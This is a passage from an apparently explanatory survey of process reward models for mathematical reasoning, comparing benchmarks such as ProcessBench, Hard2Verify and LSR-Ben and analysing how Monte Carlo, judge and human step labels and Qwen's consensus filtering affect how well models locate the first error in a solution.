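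The choice of cut-off could have put Skywork at a disadvantage. Its PRMs score each step but don't label it as correct or incorrect, so Zheng and colleagues had to decide how low a score counts as an error. They chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K subset and used it for all four subsets. This inflates the models' results on GSM8K, where the cut-off was tuned and tested on the same data, and may lower them on the other three.

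As a check, the team chose the best cut-off for each subset separately. The 7B model's score rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH, which would bring its average to 43.9. Even with this advantage, the model stays far behind the baseline. But the models were trained on different data, so the gap does not show which training method is better.

The critics also had the advantage of being able to write pages of working before deciding, while a PRM reads a solution once and returns its scores. The open critics answered eight times and the team took the most common answer, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini each answered once. Voting made a large difference for QwQ-32B-Preview. With a single answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, it averaged 49.1, below the baseline PRM's 56.5.

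Step-level training helped at small sizes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted as a critic. The baseline PRM, which starts from the same model, scored 56.5 after the team trained it on PRM800K, excluding problems that also appear in ProcessBench. In late 2024, a developer with a small model therefore had good reason to train it as a PRM, while a developer with access to a strong reasoning model got better results by prompting it to check the steps.

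### Reasoning models as critics

Reasoning models soon overtook the best PRMs. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, reported scores of 83.7 for the full release of QwQ-32B and 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best PRM in their comparison, Qwen's 72B model, scored 78.3. The team, mostly from Huawei, argues that reinforcement learning on final answers teaches a model to judge steps, without any step labels.

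Their most direct evidence comes from training the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 with rewards for correct final answers and testing it on ProcessBench along the way. Its F1 rose together with its problem-solving accuracy, and on GSM8K and MATH most of the rise in F1 came within the first 80 training steps. Part of that early gain may come from the base model learning to answer in the requested format, and the curves do not separate this from better judgement. The run still shows that a model can improve at finding errors without training on any labelled solution steps.

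Feng and colleagues also asked whether a model judges solutions better when it can solve the problem itself. The counts they published give these rates:

| Model | Correct verdicts on problems it solved | Correct verdicts on problems it did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |

The team takes this as evidence of an intrinsic link between solving and judging. Difficulty is another possible explanation, since hard problems are harder to solve and to check. Within single collections, where difficulty varies less, the link remained statistically significant in most but not all cases. The two reasoning models also judged about 70% of solutions correctly on problems they had failed to solve, so solving a problem helps in checking a solution but is not necessary.

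Feng and colleagues also gave each model its own solution to refer to while it judged a different one, much as Qwen gave its annotators reference solutions. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this raised F1 on MATH from 49.0 to 64.6, but on Omni-MATH only from 35.7 to 37.4, presumably because its own solutions there were often wrong. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing, perhaps because they already work through the problem when they check a solution.

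The reasoning models scored high on ProcessBench but were still unreliable at judging their own solutions to the hardest problems. On one problem from a Chinese olympiad, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own, of which ten were right. When Feng and colleagues used the models to choose among their own solutions, the results were slightly better than majority vote, while Qwen's 72B PRM did about as well as the vote. QwQ-32B's improvement from 86.7% to 90.0% on the 2024 AIME is one problem out of 30.

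In 2026, scores in the low eighties are still typical for strong critics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4 for Google's Gemini-3.8-flash, 81.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 80.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with extended thinking on. o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, higher than any of these, although it was tested with different prompts and settings. Models' general ability has clearly improved more since 2024 than these scores have. One possible reason is that some labels are wrong or debatable, which keeps even a perfect checker from scoring 100.

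Extended thinking helped small models most. It raised Qwen3-8B from 59.3 to 75.7 and Qwen3-4B from 54.1 to 73.6, but Gemini-3.8-flash only from 83.4 to 84.4. A small general model that thinks before it answers can now match Qwen's 7B PRM, which scores 73.5. The PRM still uses less compute, since it needs a single pass through the solution while the thinking model could write up to 32,768 tokens for each verdict. That difference matters to a developer who wants to score millions of steps during training.

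### Harder tests

ProcessBench mostly contains short solutions by older models to problems with a single final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses longer solutions by newer models, mostly to open-ended problems, which require something like a proof, so a model gains little from remembering the answer. The Salesforce team collected 80 problems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the American Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in total. By the team's count, 78.5% of the samples are open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

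The company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through a first marking and three rounds of review. Marking took 90 minutes on average, and the whole project took more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect. They were strict about justification and counted an appeal to a theorem as an error if the solution had not met the theorem's conditions.

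Unlike ProcessBench, Hard2Verify has a label for every step. To avoid ambiguity after the first error, its labels mark any step that depends on a wrong step as wrong, even if the step's own arithmetic is correct. Under this rule, step 3 of the cosine solution would be wrong. The benchmark can therefore measure both whether a model classifies each step correctly and whether it finds the first error.

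LSR-Ben goes beyond mathematics, with 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, which average 13.7 steps. Three annotators marked each solution and explained their choice. When they disagreed, they could read each other's reasons and change their minds or reply, for up to two rounds. The team discarded about 15% of the solutions, half the share discarded for ProcessBench. However, higher agreement does not guarantee better labels. The annotators held bachelor's degrees, and people who discuss a case may all come to accept a persuasive mistake.

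Scores fall sharply on both tests. The table uses first-error F1 throughout.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 45.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | – |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking | 84.4 | – | 64.4 |

On Hard2Verify, the weaker critics failed mainly because they accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 97.6% of the error-free solutions and located 1.3% of the errors. Qwen's 72B PRM instead accepted only 55.6% of the error-free solutions and located 28.1% of the errors. The percentages for error-free solutions are imprecise because the samples are small. The critics' results correspond to 42 such solutions, and those of the Qwen PRMs appear to rest on a subset with only 18, so one verdict changes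 a Qwen PRM's accuracy by more than five points. Even so, a gap of 41 points between two tests is too large to attribute to chance.

The cause of the drop on Hard2Verify is harder to determine. Compared with ProcessBench, it has more difficult problems, solutions written by stronger models, more proofs and a stricter standard of justification, and any of these could account for part of the drop. The drop on LSR-Ben is easier to explain for PRMs trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM, an 8B model with training data from other fields, scored 51.5 on ProcessBench and 34.1 on LSR-Ben, where the Qwen 7B PRM scored 26.5.

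LSR-Ben also separates two ways of getting the location wrong. In flawed solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, correct step 22.7% of the time. For the four best general models, tested without extended thinking, the figures were 26.6% and 28.6%. The general models marked steps as wrong more readily, which helped them find errors but also made them reject correct steps more often. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two types of model could complement each other.

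The prompt can change a critic's score considerably. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked for the first error and 75.7 when asked for a verdict on every step, from which Pandit and colleagues took the first error. With the second prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but ByteDance's open Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A first-error score therefore partly reflects how well a model handles that request, and a difference of a few points between two critics on ProcessBench means little.

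Later results on Hard2Verify mostly use the step-by-step task, on which scores are higher. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on it in 2025. Wang, Singh and colleagues obtained 85.3 with the newer GPT-5.4 and the same prompt, and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a longer prompt of their own. They also had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b check each solution separately and then debate their findings. Together the copies scored 82.3, at about 16% of the cost of a single check by Opus. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the marked errors, though each additional run can also add false alarms.

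That Stanford team then built a benchmark from 100 research mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. It tests proof checking more realistically, but it includes only the errors that authors disclosed, so an apparent false alarm may be a real mistake that nobody has reported.

These scores depend only on where a model says the error is, not on its explanation. A model could misread step 2 of the cosine problem, return 2 as a result, and still get full credit. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests for this on advanced proofs by comparing a model's explanation and location of the error with those of experts. This stricter standard lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9.0 points compared with grading only whether the model correctly judged a proof valid or invalid. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 65.1. Lucky verdicts are less likely on ProcessBench,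 because a guess has to match the right step out of several, but they are still possible.

### One team as tester and entrant

Qwen's PRMs led all the others on ProcessBench, but the Qwen team also built the benchmark, which could have helped its PRMs. Qwen models generated 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions, or 69%, so the phrasing and mistakes may have resembled those of the models on which Qwen's PRMs were based. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided the solutions into steps and later served as the judge that labelled steps for the released PRMs. The team also knew the benchmark's format and the weaknesses of earlier PRMs before it trained its own.

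The concern is limited because people supplied the labels and Qwen published the data, so other teams can repeat the measurements. Qwen also reported unflattering results in the first paper, where OpenAI's o1-mini scored far above every Qwen model.

Hard2Verify provides an independent check, since neither the annotators nor the models that wrote its solutions came from Qwen. Qwen's 72B and 7B models were again the best PRMs at finding the first error, scoring 37.3 and 32.5 against 28.7 for the next best, so their lead on this task does not depend on Qwen's own test. Skywork's two models were again at the bottom. The order changed when the PRMs had to classify every step. UniversalPRM-7B, whose ProcessBench score of 77.8 is close to that of Qwen's 72B model, scored 60.3, while Qwen's 72B and 7B models scored 35.5 and 42.4.

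## Training the same model on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Monte Carlo labels produce PRMs that are worse at finding errors. They trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on labels from different sources and evaluated each resulting PRM on ProcessBench.

### The first attempt

The team first used the usual Monte Carlo method on a large scale. It collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen's 7B and 72B mathematics models write six to eight solutions to each, or three to four million in total. A model of the matching size then wrote eight continuations from every step. At six steps per solution, three million solutions would need up to 144 million continuations.

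The team trained one PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels and another on soft ones. Both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, while the baseline PRM, trained on the much smaller set of human labels in PRM800K, scored 56.5. The Monte Carlo models beat the baseline only on GSM8K, where they scored 77 and it scored 68.2. On OlympiadBench they scored about 18, compared with 50.7 for the baseline.

These models were trained on different problems and solutions, so the labels were only one possible cause of the gap. The team therefore set up a more closely matched comparison.

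### Four training sets

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models and labelled each one twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation with continuations from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They also trained on the public datasets Math-Shepherd and PRM800K. The table gives each model's F1 on ProcessBench.

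| Source of the labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, Qwen | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average, judge labels came second and Monte Carlo labels last, but the order changes with the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, Qwen's Monte Carlo labels beat the judge labels by 13.1 points and the human labels by 5.8. They nearly tied with the judge labels on MATH and fell behind them by 20.0 and 16.3 points on the two olympiad collections. Averaged over the four collections, the judge labels led the Monte Carlo labels by 6.4 points. That lead would be about 10 points if each collection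 counted in proportion to its size, because GSM8K is the smallest.

The sample counts in the table are only roughly comparable. OpenAI counts 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, so the 264,000 samples listed for PRM800K can't all be separate solutions. Wang and colleagues describe their Math-Shepherd dataset as four times the size of PRM800K, but the table's counts give a ratio of 1.7. PRM800K, the human-labelled set, is the smallest by either count.

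Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd to 40.1 with Qwen's set as a sign that Monte Carlo training still improves with more data. However, the two sets also differ in their problems, solutions and completers. Comparing Qwen's set with the first attempt shows the effect of size better, because the first attempt used nearly the same procedure with more than three times as many samples. It scored 40.2.

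Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar plateau with PRMs for problems that include images in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. They trained on random subsets of 565,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, and performance soon levelled off as the subsets grew. They attribute this to label noise, which more samples of the same kind do little to remove.

### False alarms and missed errors

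F1 combines two accuracies that show how each model fails. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model located the first error, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions it accepted.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
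| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Judge, Qwen | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human, PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

The largest difference is on OlympiadBench. The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels wrongly flagged errors in 199 of the 339 error-free solutions there, compared with 10 for the PRM trained on judge labels.

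False-negative labels, which are most common on hard problems, would produce this pattern. A PRM trained on many such labels can learn to give low scores to steps in hard problems generally. The completer rarely fails on grade-school problems like those in GSM8K, where the same PRM accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions.

False alarms on error-free solutions explain only part of the low score. If the Monte Carlo model had accepted 97.1% of those in OlympiadBench and changed in no other way, its F1 would have risen only from 19.4 to 22.5, because F1 stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. But a PRM that flags correct steps also does so in flawed solutions, where a flag before the real error counts as a miss.

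A rough estimate can include the errors the PRM misses because a false alarm came first. Error-free OlympiadBench solutions average 8.7 steps, so accepting 41.3% of them corresponds to a false alarm at about 10% of steps. Many of the errors come after one to five correct steps. With three correct steps before the error, the PRM would stop too early in about 26% of flawed solutions. Without false alarms, it would locate about 17% of the errors and score about 29, while the judge-trained model scored 39.4. On these assumptions, false alarms account for about half of the gap between the two models, and failure to recognise errors accounts for the rest.

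On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo model located 129 of the 207 errors, the human-trained model 110 and the judge-trained model 91. On problems this easy, whether the final answer is correct is a good indication of whether the steps are. The judge labels were weaker partly because the judge is lenient. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used as a critic, accepted 96.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but located only 62.8% of the errors, and the PRM trained on its labels was even more lenient.

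The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd failed in the opposite way from the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. On Omni-MATH it accepted 229 of 241 error-free solutions but located only 30 of 759 errors. False-positive labels would produce this pattern because they train a model to accept wrong steps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their completer on MetaMath, which reworks problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and then used it to continue solutions to problems from those same sets. They found that a completer gave much better labels if its training data included the problems. However, that training may also help a completer recover from a wrong step.

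The missed errors may have other causes. Math-Shepherd contains no olympiad problems, and its solutions come from 7B and 13B models from 2023, so the dataset may lack the kinds of mistake found in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the model that generates the solutions and therefore transfer poorly to steps written by other models. The base model also matters. Wang and colleagues' own 7B PRM accepted 71.1% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while Qwen's version accepted 93.8%.

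A later experiment links the labelling errors more directly to the PRM's errors. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 128,000 solutions with hard Monte Carlo labels, and it averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench. They then used a language model to find successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question, and stopped counting these as successes. This correction can change a label from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1, so it removes false positives but not false negatives.

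After retraining on the corrected labels, the PRM averaged 44.3. The share of errors it located rose by 8 to 22 percentage points on each of the four collections, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted rose by less than 2 points on each. On OlympiadBench, it located 22.5% of errors, up from 12.6%, and accepted 61.2% of error-free solutions, up from 60.1%. Removing false-positive labels reduced missed errors and left false alarms almost unchanged, as expected from the account of the two labelling errors.

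### What the comparison controls for

Only two of the four PRMs in Qwen's comparison were trained on the same solutions, a set of 860,000 Qwen solutions. The 6.4-point gap between those two is therefore the best evidence about the effect of the labels. The model trained on human labels scored another 10 points higher, but that lead could also come from its different problems and solutions.

Even in the closer comparison, the judge is much larger than the PRM, with 72 billion parameters to the PRM's 7 billion. *SCAN* describes this kind of training as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one. The judge scored 58.5 on ProcessBench with a single answer and 61.2 when it took the most common of eight. The PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5 and, like the judge, accepted nearly all correct solutions but missed many errors. Some of the advantage of judge labels over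 Monte Carlo labels may therefore come from the judge's mathematical knowledge and not from checking steps directly.

But the Monte Carlo method also had an advantage, because it uses the known answer to every problem, while the judge sees only the problem and the solution. Qwen compared the two methods as people use them, so a developer choosing between them can rely on the result. To find out whether direct checking is better in principle, someone would have to repeat the experiment with judges of different sizes.

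Xie and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, because their judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about as large as the PRM it helped to train. The gain from 30.4 to 44.3 shows that a judge does not need 72 billion parameters to improve the labels. However, their judge only had to recognise a correction that the completer had already written, while Qwen's judge had to find the error unaided.

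The comparison with human labels has more confounds. OpenAI selected many of PRM800K's solutions because an earlier PRM had missed a mistake in them, and such mistakes may be more instructive than those in an ordinary sample.

Li and colleagues showed that the choice of solutions can matter even when the labelling method stays the same. They built two training sets of equal size from the same collection of Monte Carlo labels. For one, they took a random quarter of the solutions. For the other, they favoured solutions with both right and wrong steps, which raised the share of steps labelled wrong from 3.6% to 11.0%. Training on the second set produced a better PRM.

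Other differences put the human-labelled data at a disadvantage. All of its problems come from MATH, yet the PRM trained on it scored highest on both olympiad collections. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in the human-labelled data, while Qwen and Llama models wrote those in ProcessBench, so Qwen's own training solutions should have been closer in style to the test.

In an earlier best-of-N test on MATH, Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd beat one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to Math-Shepherd's larger size and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of the open models they were testing. Best-of-N measures whether a PRM picks a solution with the correct final answer, whereas ProcessBench measures whether it finds the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K won by 27.6 points despite a similar mismatch.

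The missing experiment is to add Monte Carlo and judge labels to the solutions in PRM800K, alongside the human labels, and train one PRM on each set of labels. Because the problems, solutions and number of samples would stay the same, the results would show how much of the 10-point lead comes from the human labels and how much from OpenAI's choice of which solutions to label.

Zhang and colleagues report only one training run for each set of labels, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between runs. But their three Monte Carlo models had nearly the same average score: 40.2 for both the hard-label and soft-label models from the first attempt, and 40.1 for the later model trained on 860,000 samples. All three did well on GSM8K and rejected more than half of the error-free solutions on OlympiadBench. These false alarms are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single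 run, but a 2-point gap, such as the one between judge and Monte Carlo labels on MATH, could easily be noise.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) also compared Monte Carlo and judge labels on the same solutions. They used long solutions in which a model may notice and correct a mistake, and labelled nearly a million steps both ways, with eight continuations per step for Monte Carlo and a reasoning model as the judge. The PRM trained on judge labels was better at picking solutions in best-of-N. With 64 solutions per problem, it reached 78.6% against the Monte Carlo PRM's 76.0% on solutions from a Qwen-based model, and 51.8% against 43.6% on solutions from a Llama-based one. The Monte Carlo labels took about 23,040 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 83 GPU-seconds per step.

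This result supports Qwen's ranking of judge and Monte Carlo labels but adds little evidence about how well the models find errors, because the test scores final answers. The judge also used a different definition of a correct step. It was instructed to accept a step that repairs an earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach, and to reject one that builds on the mistake.

### Checking the labels without training a model

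Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels before any training, using steps from the PRM800K test set. They generated hard labels from eight continuations with each of seven Qwen completers, and the labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A larger completer did not help. The general 32B model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5B model trained for mathematics reached 65.5%.

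Wang and colleagues had reported much better agreement in 2023, with 86% of their hard labels correct when they used four continuations from a 70B completer. They checked 160 steps from GSM8K, where Qwen's Monte Carlo model also did best. The steps in PRM800K come from harder problems, and many belong to solutions that OpenAI selected because they had misled a PRM. The two figures suggest that Monte Carlo labels are fairly accurate on easy problems and poor on hard problems or misleading solutions.

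The labels also depend on the completer. Yang and colleagues had a Qwen-based and a Llama-based model label the same 1,000 solutions, and the two gave identical hard labels for 79% of the steps. They agreed less often on solutions with more steps. Where the labels differ, at least one must be wrong, so the completers' average error rate across all the steps was at least 10.5%, and higher if both mislabeled any of the same steps.

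### Hard and soft labels

In Qwen's first attempt, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed almost the same, both in their averages and in the underlying accuracies. On OlympiadBench, both located 13.2% of the errors, and they accepted 28.0% and 29.2% of the error-free solutions.

This similarity is surprising. A PRM that fits its soft labels perfectly scores a step below 0.5 if the completer succeeds less than half the time. A PRM that perfectly fits hard labels from eight continuations does so only if the success rate is under about 8%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the soft-label PRM should therefore reject far more steps. The results would make sense if the team adjusted the cut-off for soft labels or if neither PRM fitted its labels closely.

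Wang and colleagues had also found no clear difference between hard and soft labels when they used the resulting PRMs to select solutions. They suggested that the hard labels were already good enough. Zhang and colleagues instead explained their own result by arguing that both kinds of label were so noisy that any difference disappeared.

To test this, the Qwen team took 3 million samples with Monte Carlo labels and applied consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on which step contains the first error. This left 1.5 million samples. The team trained PRMs with hard and soft labels on both sets. PRMs trained on the full set performed about equally with either kind of label, but those trained on the filtered set did clearly better with hard labels, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

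An example shows why filtering would help hard labels more than soft labels. Suppose three of eight continuations from a correct step in a hard problem succeed, and the judge also accepts the step. If the solution passes the filter, the step's hard label is 1, which agrees with both methods. Its soft label is still 0.375, so the PRM is trained to give the step a low score even though filtering has confirmed that it is correct.

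*MM-PRM* (2025), a project on mathematics problems with images, argues for using the success rate itself as a soft label. It says that a sound step may have a low success rate because the problem is difficult or the completer is uncertain, and that converting the rate to a yes-or-no label can then misrepresent the step. This objection is strongest against a high threshold, which would mark many sound steps as wrong. Under the most lenient threshold, a single success is enough for a label of 1, while a soft label would still give the sound step a low score.

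### The threshold for a wrong step

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of continuations that must succeed for a step to count as correct. They trained on the 3 million samples with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, in increments of 1/8. Performance on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 fell as the threshold rose. Labeling a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed worked best, and they used this rule in their other experiments with hard labels.

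This may be because the Monte Carlo model already rejected too many correct solutions on OlympiadBench under the most lenient rule, and a stricter rule would label still more correct steps as wrong. The table shows the effect on a solution with six correct steps, assuming that each step has a 40% success rate and that the results are independent.

| Successes required out of 8 | Chance that all six steps get the label 1 |
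|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

Success rates usually rise towards the end of a correct solution, so these figures are only an illustration. But even one wrongly rejected step does harm beyond its own label, because Qwen removes all steps after the first one labelled wrong. The PRM is trained to treat a correct step as an error and is not trained on the correct steps that follow it.

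Eight failures are still weak evidence that a step is wrong, so *GenPRM* (2025) draws more continuations for harder problems. It uses 128 per step when the completer's estimated success rate at the start is below 10%, and 32 for the easiest problems. The chance that all 128 continuations fail exceeds 5% only if the step's success rate is below about 2.3%. With eight continuations, that threshold is about 31%.

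However, false positives also become more common. Li and colleagues used labels based on 16 continuations and the same lenient rule. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step would be labeled 1 in 81% of cases. Only 3.57% of the steps in their data were labeled 0.

Li and colleagues suspected that many of the steps with very few successes were wrong, and tested this by selecting the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates. In this set, 12.6% of steps were labelled wrong, compared with 11.0% in the set that favoured solutions with steps labelled both right and wrong, but it trained a worse PRM. They blame the doubtful positive labels, although the two sets also contained different solutions.

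Their remedy is to keep the lenient threshold but train only on selected solutions. They score each solution by how evenly it mixes right and wrong steps and by how often the completer succeeded from the steps labelled right. Their 8B PRM trained on the top-scoring tenth of solutions matched the one trained on the full set.

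## Consensus filtering and the released Qwen models

Judge labels produced a PRM that was better at finding errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels, but Zhang and colleagues still used both kinds of label. They combined them through consensus filtering and trained the two released PRMs on the solutions that passed.

### The recipe

The procedure starts from the same large collection of problems as the team's first attempt.

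1. Qwen's mathematics models write several solutions to each problem.
2. A completer writes eight continuations from every step, and a single success gives the step the hard label 1.
3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge, reads each solution and stops at the first error.
4. The team keeps a solution only if the two methods agree on the first error, or if both find none.
5. The team removes every step after the error.
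6. It trains the PRM on the remaining steps with cross-entropy.

Suppose that seven of the eight continuations from step 1 of the flamingo solution succeed, but none succeed from step 2, which counts the repainted birds twice. The hard labels are 1 and 0, so the Monte Carlo method places the first error in step 2. If the judge also places it there, the solution stays in the training set. The PRM learns to score step 1 high and step 2 low, and steps 3 and 4 are left out of its training.

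Now suppose that two of the eight continuations from step 2 recount the birds and reach 24, but none from step 3 do. Step 2 then gets the label 1, and the Monte Carlo method puts the first error in step 3. The judge still puts it in step 2. The filter doesn't determine which method is right, so the team discards the whole solution even though the judge was correct.

### Why agreement removes noise

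Suppose each method gives the right verdict on a solution with probability $p$, the two methods make mistakes independently, and a wrong verdict is equally likely to be any of $m$ alternatives. The share of solutions on which they agree is

$$p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{m}$$

and the share of these with correct labels is $p^2$ divided by that sum. With $p=0.6$ and $m=5$, the methods agree on 39% of the solutions, and 92% of those have correct labels. Two mediocre labellers can produce fairly clean data because there is only one way to be right and several ways to be wrong.

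The two methods fail in different ways. Monte Carlo estimation marks correct steps as wrong when a problem is too hard for the completer, while the judge seldom rejects correct work. As a critic on ProcessBench, the judge accepted 90.9% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions. The filter should therefore remove most of the Monte Carlo method's false negatives.

Missed errors are harder to remove, because the judge located only 36.6% of the errors in Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labels miss an error when a continuation repairs it or reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. So a solution with the right answer but a subtle gap in its argument can pass both checks. The completer, the judge and the PRM's base model all belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so they may also make the same mistakes. In the example above, the methods make the same mistake in about 3% of all solutions. If they did so in 10%,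 only 78% of the surviving labels would be correct.

The filter also changes the mix of solutions in the training set. If the completer recovers from a mistake 30% of the time, all eight continuations fail in only 6% of cases, so the filter would discard about 94% of such solutions even with a perfect judge. If the completer recovers 1% of the time, the filter would keep 92%. The training set therefore contains disproportionately many mistakes that the completer rarely repairs. The filter also discards many correct solutions to problems that the completer rarely solves.

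### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues first applied the filter to the 860,000 solutions from their label comparison, and about 40% passed. A PRM trained on this smaller set clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge labels, which had scored 46.5. In the larger experiment with hard and soft labels, half of the 3 million solutions passed.

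The team presents this as efficient use of data. Training on the filtered set takes less compute, but labelling takes more, since every solution needs both kinds of label before the team can discard it. The comparison also lacks a control PRM trained on a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions. That PRM might have matched one trained on the full set too, in which case the Monte Carlo labels would have added nothing.

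The results at larger scale are stronger evidence. With unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, going from 860,000 solutions to more than 3 million left the score at about 40. The released 7B model, trained on filtered data built the same way as the larger set, scored 73.5. Noise may therefore have hidden the benefit of more data. However, it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the filter, because the larger set also included solutions by newer models and the team reports no PRM trained on judge labels alone at that scale.

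Qwen's paper does not state the size of the final training set, and other papers give different figures. *GenPRM* puts it at about 344,000 samples, which is 40% of 860,000. Xie and colleagues give 1.5 million, and *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.8 million. The larger figures fit the recipe better, since six to eight solutions for each of 500,000 problems make 3 to 4 million before filtering.

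### The scores of the released models

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of errors located and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions accepted. The last column is the average F1.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 43.8 / 62.2 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 61.2 |
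| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 / 96.4 | 68.0 / 90.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 / 97.9 | 74.2 / 88.2 | 67.9 / 82.0 | 64.8 / 78.8 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 87.9 |

Qwen's 7B model scored 31.4 points higher than Skywork's 7B model, which has the same base model, and the gap was widest on the olympiad collections. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini still scored far higher than both Qwen PRMs.

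The 72B model has about ten times as many parameters as the 7B model but scored only 4.8 points higher. It located more errors in every collection but also raised more false alarms in three of the four.

These results also provide a rough check for the blind spot that the two labelling methods should share. If the filter had often accepted flawed solutions with right answers as correct, the PRM should be worse at finding errors in such solutions. On MATH and Omni-MATH, the 7B model located 68.1% and 56.0% of these errors, about the same as its rates for errors in general. On OlympiadBench it did somewhat worse, locating 48.4% of them, compared with 55.7% of errors overall. So the blind spot seems to have had a limited effect, at least on the mistakes that ProcessBench contains.

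### The distillation objection

The 7B model learned partly from the verdicts of a judge ten times its size, so its success may come from distilling the judge's ability. If so, the result would be evidence for using a large judge and not for consensus filtering.
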